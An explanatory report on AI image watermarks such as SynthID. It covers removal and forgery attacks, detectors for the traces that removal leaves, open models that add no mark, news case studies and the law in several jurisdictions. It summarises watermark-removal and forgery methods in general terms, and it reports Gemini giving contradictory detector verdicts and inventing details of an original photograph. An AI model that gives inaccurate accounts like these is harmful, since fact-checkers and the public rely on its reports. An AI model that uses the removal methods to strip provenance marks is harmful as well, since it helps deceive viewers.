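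The test used only 20 images from Google's Imagen 3, so its 20 successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. The researchers had no direct access to the detector, so they asked Gemini, whose answers about SynthID can be inconsistent. It is somewhat reassuring that Gemini still found the mark in all 20 images after the milder VAE attack. A larger test with Google's public detector would be much more convincing.

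MarkNull weakens the statistical link that remains between a generated image's compressed representation and the noise the image was generated from, while keeping the picture similar. It needs a public image model but no access to the watermarking system. The faster version takes half a second per image on one data-centre processor, or about 170,000 images a day. If the SynthID result holds up, the computing required will not stop anyone who has the software from removing watermarks.

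Cao and colleagues base their claim that the attack causes no perceptible damage on computed quality scores. In their mildest successful test on SynthID, the typical pixel change was about 5% of the brightness range, larger than the change StegaStamp makes when it adds a watermark. People may not notice such a change in a busy photograph, but it could matter to someone who needs a faithful copy.

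Before MarkNull, researchers at the University of Waterloo had already attacked SynthID with a tool called UnMarker, which they presented in 2025. A watermark must be both invisible and hard to damage, and they argue that any such mark has to alter how brightness varies across the picture. UnMarker therefore looks for unusual patterns of variation and disrupts them. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* announced that UnMarker could remove any AI image watermark, which is hard to reconcile with the success rate it gave of "more than 50 per cent" across several systems, including SynthID.

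Later tests of UnMarker gave mixed results. Cao and colleagues found that it removed SynthID from all 20 of their images, but decoders for eight other watermarks still read 92% of the bits correctly on average. It also took more than 700 seconds per image, or about 120 images a day on one processor, so it challenges Google's cost-based defence much less than MarkNull does.

### Other image watermarks, video and audio

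On the same eight watermarks, MarkNull reduced the share of bits read correctly to 53%, compared with about 80% after simple regeneration and 50% from guessing. MarkNull also cut detection of Tree-Ring from 100% to 43%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Starting-noise marks are harder to remove by simple regeneration, but newer attacks have taken away much of that advantage.

Cao and colleagues also attacked VideoShield and VideoMark, two watermarks that hide bits in the starting noise of a video generator. Simple regeneration of each frame left at least 97% of VideoShield's bits readable. MarkNull reduced the readable share to about 50% for both systems, with some loss of picture quality, while its faster version left 76% of VideoShield's bits readable. The clips had only 16 frames, less than a second at normal speed. Longer clips may be harder to attack if the decoder can combine evidence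 from more frames.

To erase a payload, an attacker has to bring the decoder's bit accuracy close to 50%. Two other attacks reduced VideoMark's accuracy to 24% and 17%, which is less complete removal than 50% would be, because flipping every decoded bit would raise the accuracy to 76% and 83%.

The proof by Zhao and colleagues applies to audio as well as images. AudioSeal adds a faint sound wave to a recording, so the same mathematics applies if someone adds noise and rebuilds the speech. How natural the rebuilt voice would sound depends on the audio denoiser and can't be determined from the proof.

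### Forging a mark

Forgery can damage a watermarking company more directly than removal, because someone could make an obscene or defamatory picture appear to come from its model. Saberi and colleagues showed that forging a watermark doesn't require the secret key. They had watermarking systems mark an image of random noise, then blended that image faintly into real photographs. The detectors classified many of the photographs as watermarked. Every system they tested became less reliable, though RivaGAN, one of the older neural watermarks, was the most resistant.

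Someone can forge a watermark by copying it from one picture to another if the mark remains readable after the move. SynthID's marks depend on the content of the image, which should make them harder to copy this way. Gowal and colleagues suggest adding fingerprinting as a second check, so that the company would accept a suspect file as its own only if the file had the right payload and matched a record in the database. This would stop many forgeries, but the company would have to keep the records and could not confirm images older than its retention period.

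An attacker with access to a watermark encoder can remove one mark and forge another in the same step. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) added second watermarks to images that already had one. Applying Pixel Seal or Video Seal twice almost completely erased the first message, and the decoder read 99% of the second message correctly. This damaged the picture less than half as much as the strongest regeneration attacks they compared.

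Two watermarks resisted better. After an attack, the detector still found 99% of RoSteALS marks and 86% of marks from Watermark Anything, the Meta model that came second in Google's test. But for both, the decoder read at most about three-quarters of the bits, too few to recover the original message.

An attacker doesn't have to know in advance which watermark an image carries. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise eight watermarks from the image alone, and it was right 95% of the time on images like those in its training set and 88% on a different collection. It also labelled about a third of the unmarked images in the second collection as marked. That would make it a poor public detector, but an attacker loses little by trying to remove a watermark that isn't there.

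They didn't test SynthID, and outsiders can't download its encoder. Overwriting harms tracing more than detection. If the second mark comes from the same company's system, a detector that looks for any mark from that system may still flag the image as AI-generated, but the payload will point to the wrong customer. Even if the encoder is private, someone can discredit a real photograph by retouching it slightly with a tool that adds marks.

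### Traces left by removal

An attacker who removes a watermark usually wants the image to pass as ordinary. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested whether current attacks achieve this. They trained a separate detector for each of six removal methods, using that method's outputs and ordinary images. With a target of 1% false positives, every detector caught at least 99% of its method's outputs. A single detector for all six methods caught 97.6%.

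They then tested five of the methods, each on 150 images marked by a system that hides a coded pattern in the starting noise. A fully successful attack had to remove the mark, keep the picture close to the original and escape the trace detector. The table includes CtrlRegen+, which guides regeneration to preserve the scene, and NFPA, which rebuilds the picture as if it were the next frame of a video.

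| Attack | Mark removed | Close to original | Escaped trace detector | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Regeneration (Zhao and colleagues) | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk (Zhang and colleagues) | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the 750 images met all three conditions. This is the best evidence that removing a watermark doesn't make an image look untouched, but the defender had a large advantage because each detector was trained on thousands of examples of the attack it was meant to detect. The test also didn't include MarkNull. Cao and colleagues built a detector for MarkNull that worked well on some watermarks, but the scores of attacked and untouched images still overlapped, especially for the faster version.

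Ordinary compression hides some of the traces that watermark removal leaves. After JPEG compression, a detector for UnMarker, a removal attack, caught only 70% of the attack's outputs at a 1% false positive rate. At 0.1%, a more realistic rate for a large platform, it caught 41%.

Attackers can also alter images to fool a detector they already have. Goonatilake and Ateniese did this to CtrlRegen+ outputs and succeeded 99.97% of the time. A newly trained detector could then separate the altered images from clean ones perfectly, but a defender would first have to collect examples of the new attack. Goonatilake and Ateniese also proved that, under idealised assumptions, an attacker could leave no trace by keeping the scene and redrawing its fine detail exactly as it might appear in a clean image. None of the methods they tested comes close to leaving no trace.

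Even a reliable trace detector would reveal less than a watermark does, because it can show only that someone probably ran an image through a removal tool. A real photograph that has been through the same tool can carry the same traces, so a platform could use them as a reason to look more closely at an image, but not as proof that AI made it.

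## Whether watermarking can work when open models add no mark

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers control the software that would add a watermark, so they can often generate pictures without one instead of having to remove it afterward.

When an open model's software adds the watermark to finished images, users need no skill to skip that step. For *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) disabled the built-in watermarker in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, to generate 500 unmarked images. Disabling the watermarker does not reduce image quality, and it leaves no traces of removal for a detector to find because no watermark was ever added.

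A mark trained into the model's weights, such as Meta's Stable Signature, doesn't depend on a separate watermarking step that users could skip. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that this can remove the mark without spoiling the images.

Two recent papers on text models measured how quickly marks in the weights fade. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that its own method still detected 70% of marked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500 steps, compared with 48% and 23% for the best older methods. These figures allow a 5% false positive rate, which is far too high for a large platform. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports a similar decline for every watermark it tested on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. It also cites evidence that training a model to follow instructions can weaken the mark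 in its answers while leaving it strong in general text. A user who only wants a more helpful model may damage the mark by accident. Marks in image models may fade at a different rate, but users can retrain those models too.

An open model can also pick up a mark from its training data. *BitMark* (2025) describes a watermark for the image generator Infinity and reports that other image models trained or fine-tuned on marked pictures produce marked pictures themselves. This could help to identify some open models whose makers add no watermark. But the mark would identify the company whose images the developer trained on, not the model that made the picture. The BitMark result also doesn't show that SynthID would spread in the same way.

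### If the watermarking software is public

Google could offer SynthID to the developers of open models, since a mark added after generation works with any generator. Gowal and colleagues considered publishing the encoder, the decoder or both, but by their analysis this would do little to stop deliberate deception.

A public decoder may let an attacker find a single pattern of pixel changes that hides the mark in many images, and with a public encoder, the attacker can make unlimited pairs of marked and unmarked images to compare. Gowal and colleagues conclude that removal becomes so easy that it is no longer the main threat. Forgery matters more, because a public encoder lets anyone put the mark on a real photograph.

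Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting forgery with payloads derived from a private key. An outsider could then add a mark but couldn't work out a valid payload for it. If the decoder were also public, though, the outsider could read a valid payload from a genuine marked image and reuse it, unless each payload depended on its image. They also warn that publishing one version of SynthID could help attackers build substitutes for the private versions. A public watermark would still be useful to people who want to disclose that they used AI.

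### The case against and the case for

Critics emphasise that adoption is voluntary and that images from open-source models and non-participating companies carry no SynthID mark, as The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) describes. Someone determined to deceive can choose one of those tools. Nemecek has also argued, in earlier work with other colleagues, that watermarking is only symbolic compliance unless independent bodies check it.

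A second criticism is that marking some fakes makes the others more believable. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, expects many people to check a picture, see that it has no SynthID mark and conclude that it may be real. He gave Google's public detector an image made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. The detector found no mark. Its response included the accurate caveat that a company outside the scheme might have made the image, but this helps only people who read past the first line.

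Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. The researchers tested fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines, not watermarks on images, so the size of the effect may be different for watermarks.

Defenders of watermarking reply that most people who make fakes use a popular service and don't change its settings. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared watermarking to other security measures that are useful but imperfect. She said that catching even 90% of cases, a figure she used as an illustration, would be a great improvement on catching none.

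People who spread fakes are often careless. In March 2026, PolitiFact (2026) found pictures on X of US soldiers supposedly captured by Iran, some of which still had the visible Gemini logo in the corner. Someone who doesn't crop out a logo is unlikely to run a regeneration attack. The fact-checking site Snopes now uses SynthID in nearly all of its articles debunking fake images, though it advises against relying on SynthID alone. The mark is therefore useful to fact-checkers, but the share of all fakes it catches is unknown because nobody has a full count of the fakes that carry no mark.

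Both sides can be right, because fewer fakes get past a check as more services add marks, but people also have more reason to trust a picture that passes. That trust helps a deceiver who uses an open model. Suppose half of the suspicious pictures that people check are AI-generated, and the detector finds a mark in 60% of those and never raises a false alarm. A picture in which it finds no mark then has a 29% chance of being AI-generated. If the detector found a mark in 90% of the AI-generated pictures, that chance would fall to 9%.

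### The McConnell pictures

In July 2026 a picture that appeared to show Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread on X and Reddit. McConnell had been in hospital and out of public view for weeks. In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, Payne (2026) used OpenAI's public tool to check a copy posted on 7 July and found a SynthID mark. Snopes also found the mark, and The Next Web reports that it had survived screenshots.

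This case supports the defenders of watermarking. Whoever made the picture used a mainstream service that had adopted SynthID only seven weeks earlier, and the mark survived the kind of sharing that usually removes metadata.

But the watermark may not have been essential. Payne also noticed tubes that connected to nothing, waxy skin and distorted machines, and found no credible news reports of the scene. The picture had already gone viral by the time fact-checkers exposed it, and a platform that scanned uploads automatically could have labelled it much sooner.

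On 12 July McConnell's office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility with his wife. Some social media users called it AI-generated, and others said it dated from 2023. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, checked it with the OpenAI and Google tools, and neither found a mark. A watermark had exposed the fake within days, but the absence of one did little to show that this photograph was real, because an open model would have left no mark either. McCullough also consulted two digital forensics experts, who found no evidence of AI generation, and the newspaper in McConnell's hand matched that day's *Washington Post*.

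### When the detector gives a wrong or confusing answer

In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. Reporters at The Intercept asked Gemini to check the White House version for SynthID (*Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide*, 2026). Gemini first answered that Google's AI had probably made or altered it, and The Intercept published that finding. When Google couldn't reproduce the result, the reporters tried again, and Gemini called the picture authentic without mentioning SynthID. On a third attempt it said that, according to SynthID, the picture was not made with Google AI.

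The White House didn't dispute that someone had doctored the picture, but Google never explained the three answers. Either the first answer was a false alarm or the third missed a real watermark. The reporters saw only the chatbot's account of the detector's result, so the error may have come from the chatbot rather than the watermark.

A later error did come from the chatbot. For *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, Schenk took a photo and a video with a phone and had Gemini generate one of each. In four separate chats, he uploaded a real file and an AI-generated one, in different orders, and asked about each in turn. Every time, Gemini gave the same answer for the second file as for the first. So a real photo could get a false positive just because someone had checked a fake before it. Google told Schenk on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. This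 error doesn't obviously explain the January case, where Gemini gave different answers about pictures that the reporters had uploaded together.

Even a correct detection can come with a false explanation. Gemini correctly told Novak that AI had generated or edited a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with a McDonald's mascot. It then described an original photograph that didn't exist, including a date and a golf course. A standalone detector is safer than a chatbot because its output leaves less room for made-up details.

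Meta's detector had a more basic problem with cropped images. In *Meta AI image detector fails*, a Reuters analysis, Vyas and Davis (2026) generated 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image and ran them through Meta's public checker. It recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after the reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. With only 40 pictures, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. But people often crop pictures without meaning to hide anything, so even a 40% miss rate is a serious weakness. It is also far from Barrington's 90%.

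Detectors also flagged photographs that were apparently real. In October Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found five images shared by politicians that Google's detector had reported as made or edited with AI, though the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. In November Congressman Ro Khanna posted a photo of himself watching football with his father, and OpenAI's tool found a SynthID mark in it. According to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026), Khanna said he had used AI to blur some family photos in the background. He then posted a version with those photos blocked out, and the tool found no mark in it.

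If Khanna's account is right, the detector worked correctly but still gave a misleading impression, because it can't distinguish a retouched photo from an invented one. As AI editing becomes routine, more photographs of real scenes will carry marks, and a mark will be weaker evidence that a scene was invented.

### Combining watermarks, metadata and a database

OpenAI and Google argue for combining several methods. A checker would read the C2PA metadata first, then look for a watermark if the metadata was missing, and could also search a company's database of fingerprints from its past output. The methods tend to fail in different ways. Gowal and colleagues expect watermarks to miss files more often than they raise false alarms, and fingerprint searches to do the opposite.

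The watermark can also help reconnect a file with its metadata. C2PA normally ties a record to a file with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's exact bytes. Resaving the picture changes the bytes and breaks the link, even if the picture looks the same. The standard therefore allows "soft bindings", which use a watermark or a description of the picture's appearance. These survive resaving, but an attacker may be able to craft a different picture that matches the same record.

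Watermarks, metadata and company databases don't help when someone uses an open model, adds no watermark or metadata, and the output is in no company's database. Checking that output requires a classifier. In 2026 Nvidia released one for video, intended for newsrooms and content moderators. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification project of the European Broadcasting Union, had mixed results with the demo.

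A combined system also has to handle conflicting signals. Nemecek and colleagues added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark to their 500 AI-generated images, then attached a C2PA record to each that listed only an edit in a photo editor. They left out the optional field that discloses the use of AI. The signatures were still valid because they show only who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, not whether the record is true.

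| C2PA record | AI watermark | What a checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | No evidence of origin |
| Missing or invalid | Found | AI probably made or edited the file |
| Valid | Not found | The record is the only evidence |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | The two signals agree |
| Valid, doesn't mention AI | Found | The two signals conflict |

The metadata alone would show a properly signed, human-edited picture. Nemecek and colleagues proposed checking the metadata against the watermark and flagging conflicts. Their method classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including copies they had compressed, slightly cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot.

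The perfect score came under easy conditions, because the researchers knew which watermark to look for and used only mild edits. They also signed the records with a self-issued certificate, which a checker that trusts only recognised issuers would flag. The weakness is still real, because a legitimate signer can leave out the same field. Checking both the watermark and the record reveals a conflict but not which of them is misleading. A genuine photograph with a valid camera record would produce the same conflict if someone had blurred part of it with AI or forged a watermark on it.

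### What the law requires

Governments have begun to make marking compulsory. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as far as this is technically feasible, with exceptions such as standard editing that doesn't substantially change the original. A separate duty to tell the public applies to deepfakes and some published text. EBU Spotlight overstates the law when it describes a duty, since 2 August 2026, to label all AI-generated or modified content. In October, OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU to comply with the law. The first draft of the voluntary code that accompanies Article 50, from December 2025, asked companies to combine methods because no single one was good enough.

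The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules but not from Article 50. It is less clear what a developer who releases only the weights must do, because the marking duty applies to AI systems and the Act treats a model as one component of a system. The Act's duties for users also don't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the Act would be hard to enforce against someone who removes a mark at home.

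California's AI Transparency Act requires makers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. An amendment signed in October 2025 moved the start date to 2 August 2026. A company that licenses its model must require licensees to keep the disclosure working, and must revoke the licence if it finds that a licensee has disabled it. From January 2027, the amendment also bars websites that offer model weights or code for download from knowingly hosting generators that don't add the disclosures. This is the most direct attempt of the three to deal with open models, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

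China's labelling rules, in effect since 1 September 2025, require online services to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. A service may supply content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep records for at least six months. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or providing tools to do so. They have no separate provision for developers who publish a model's weights without running a service.
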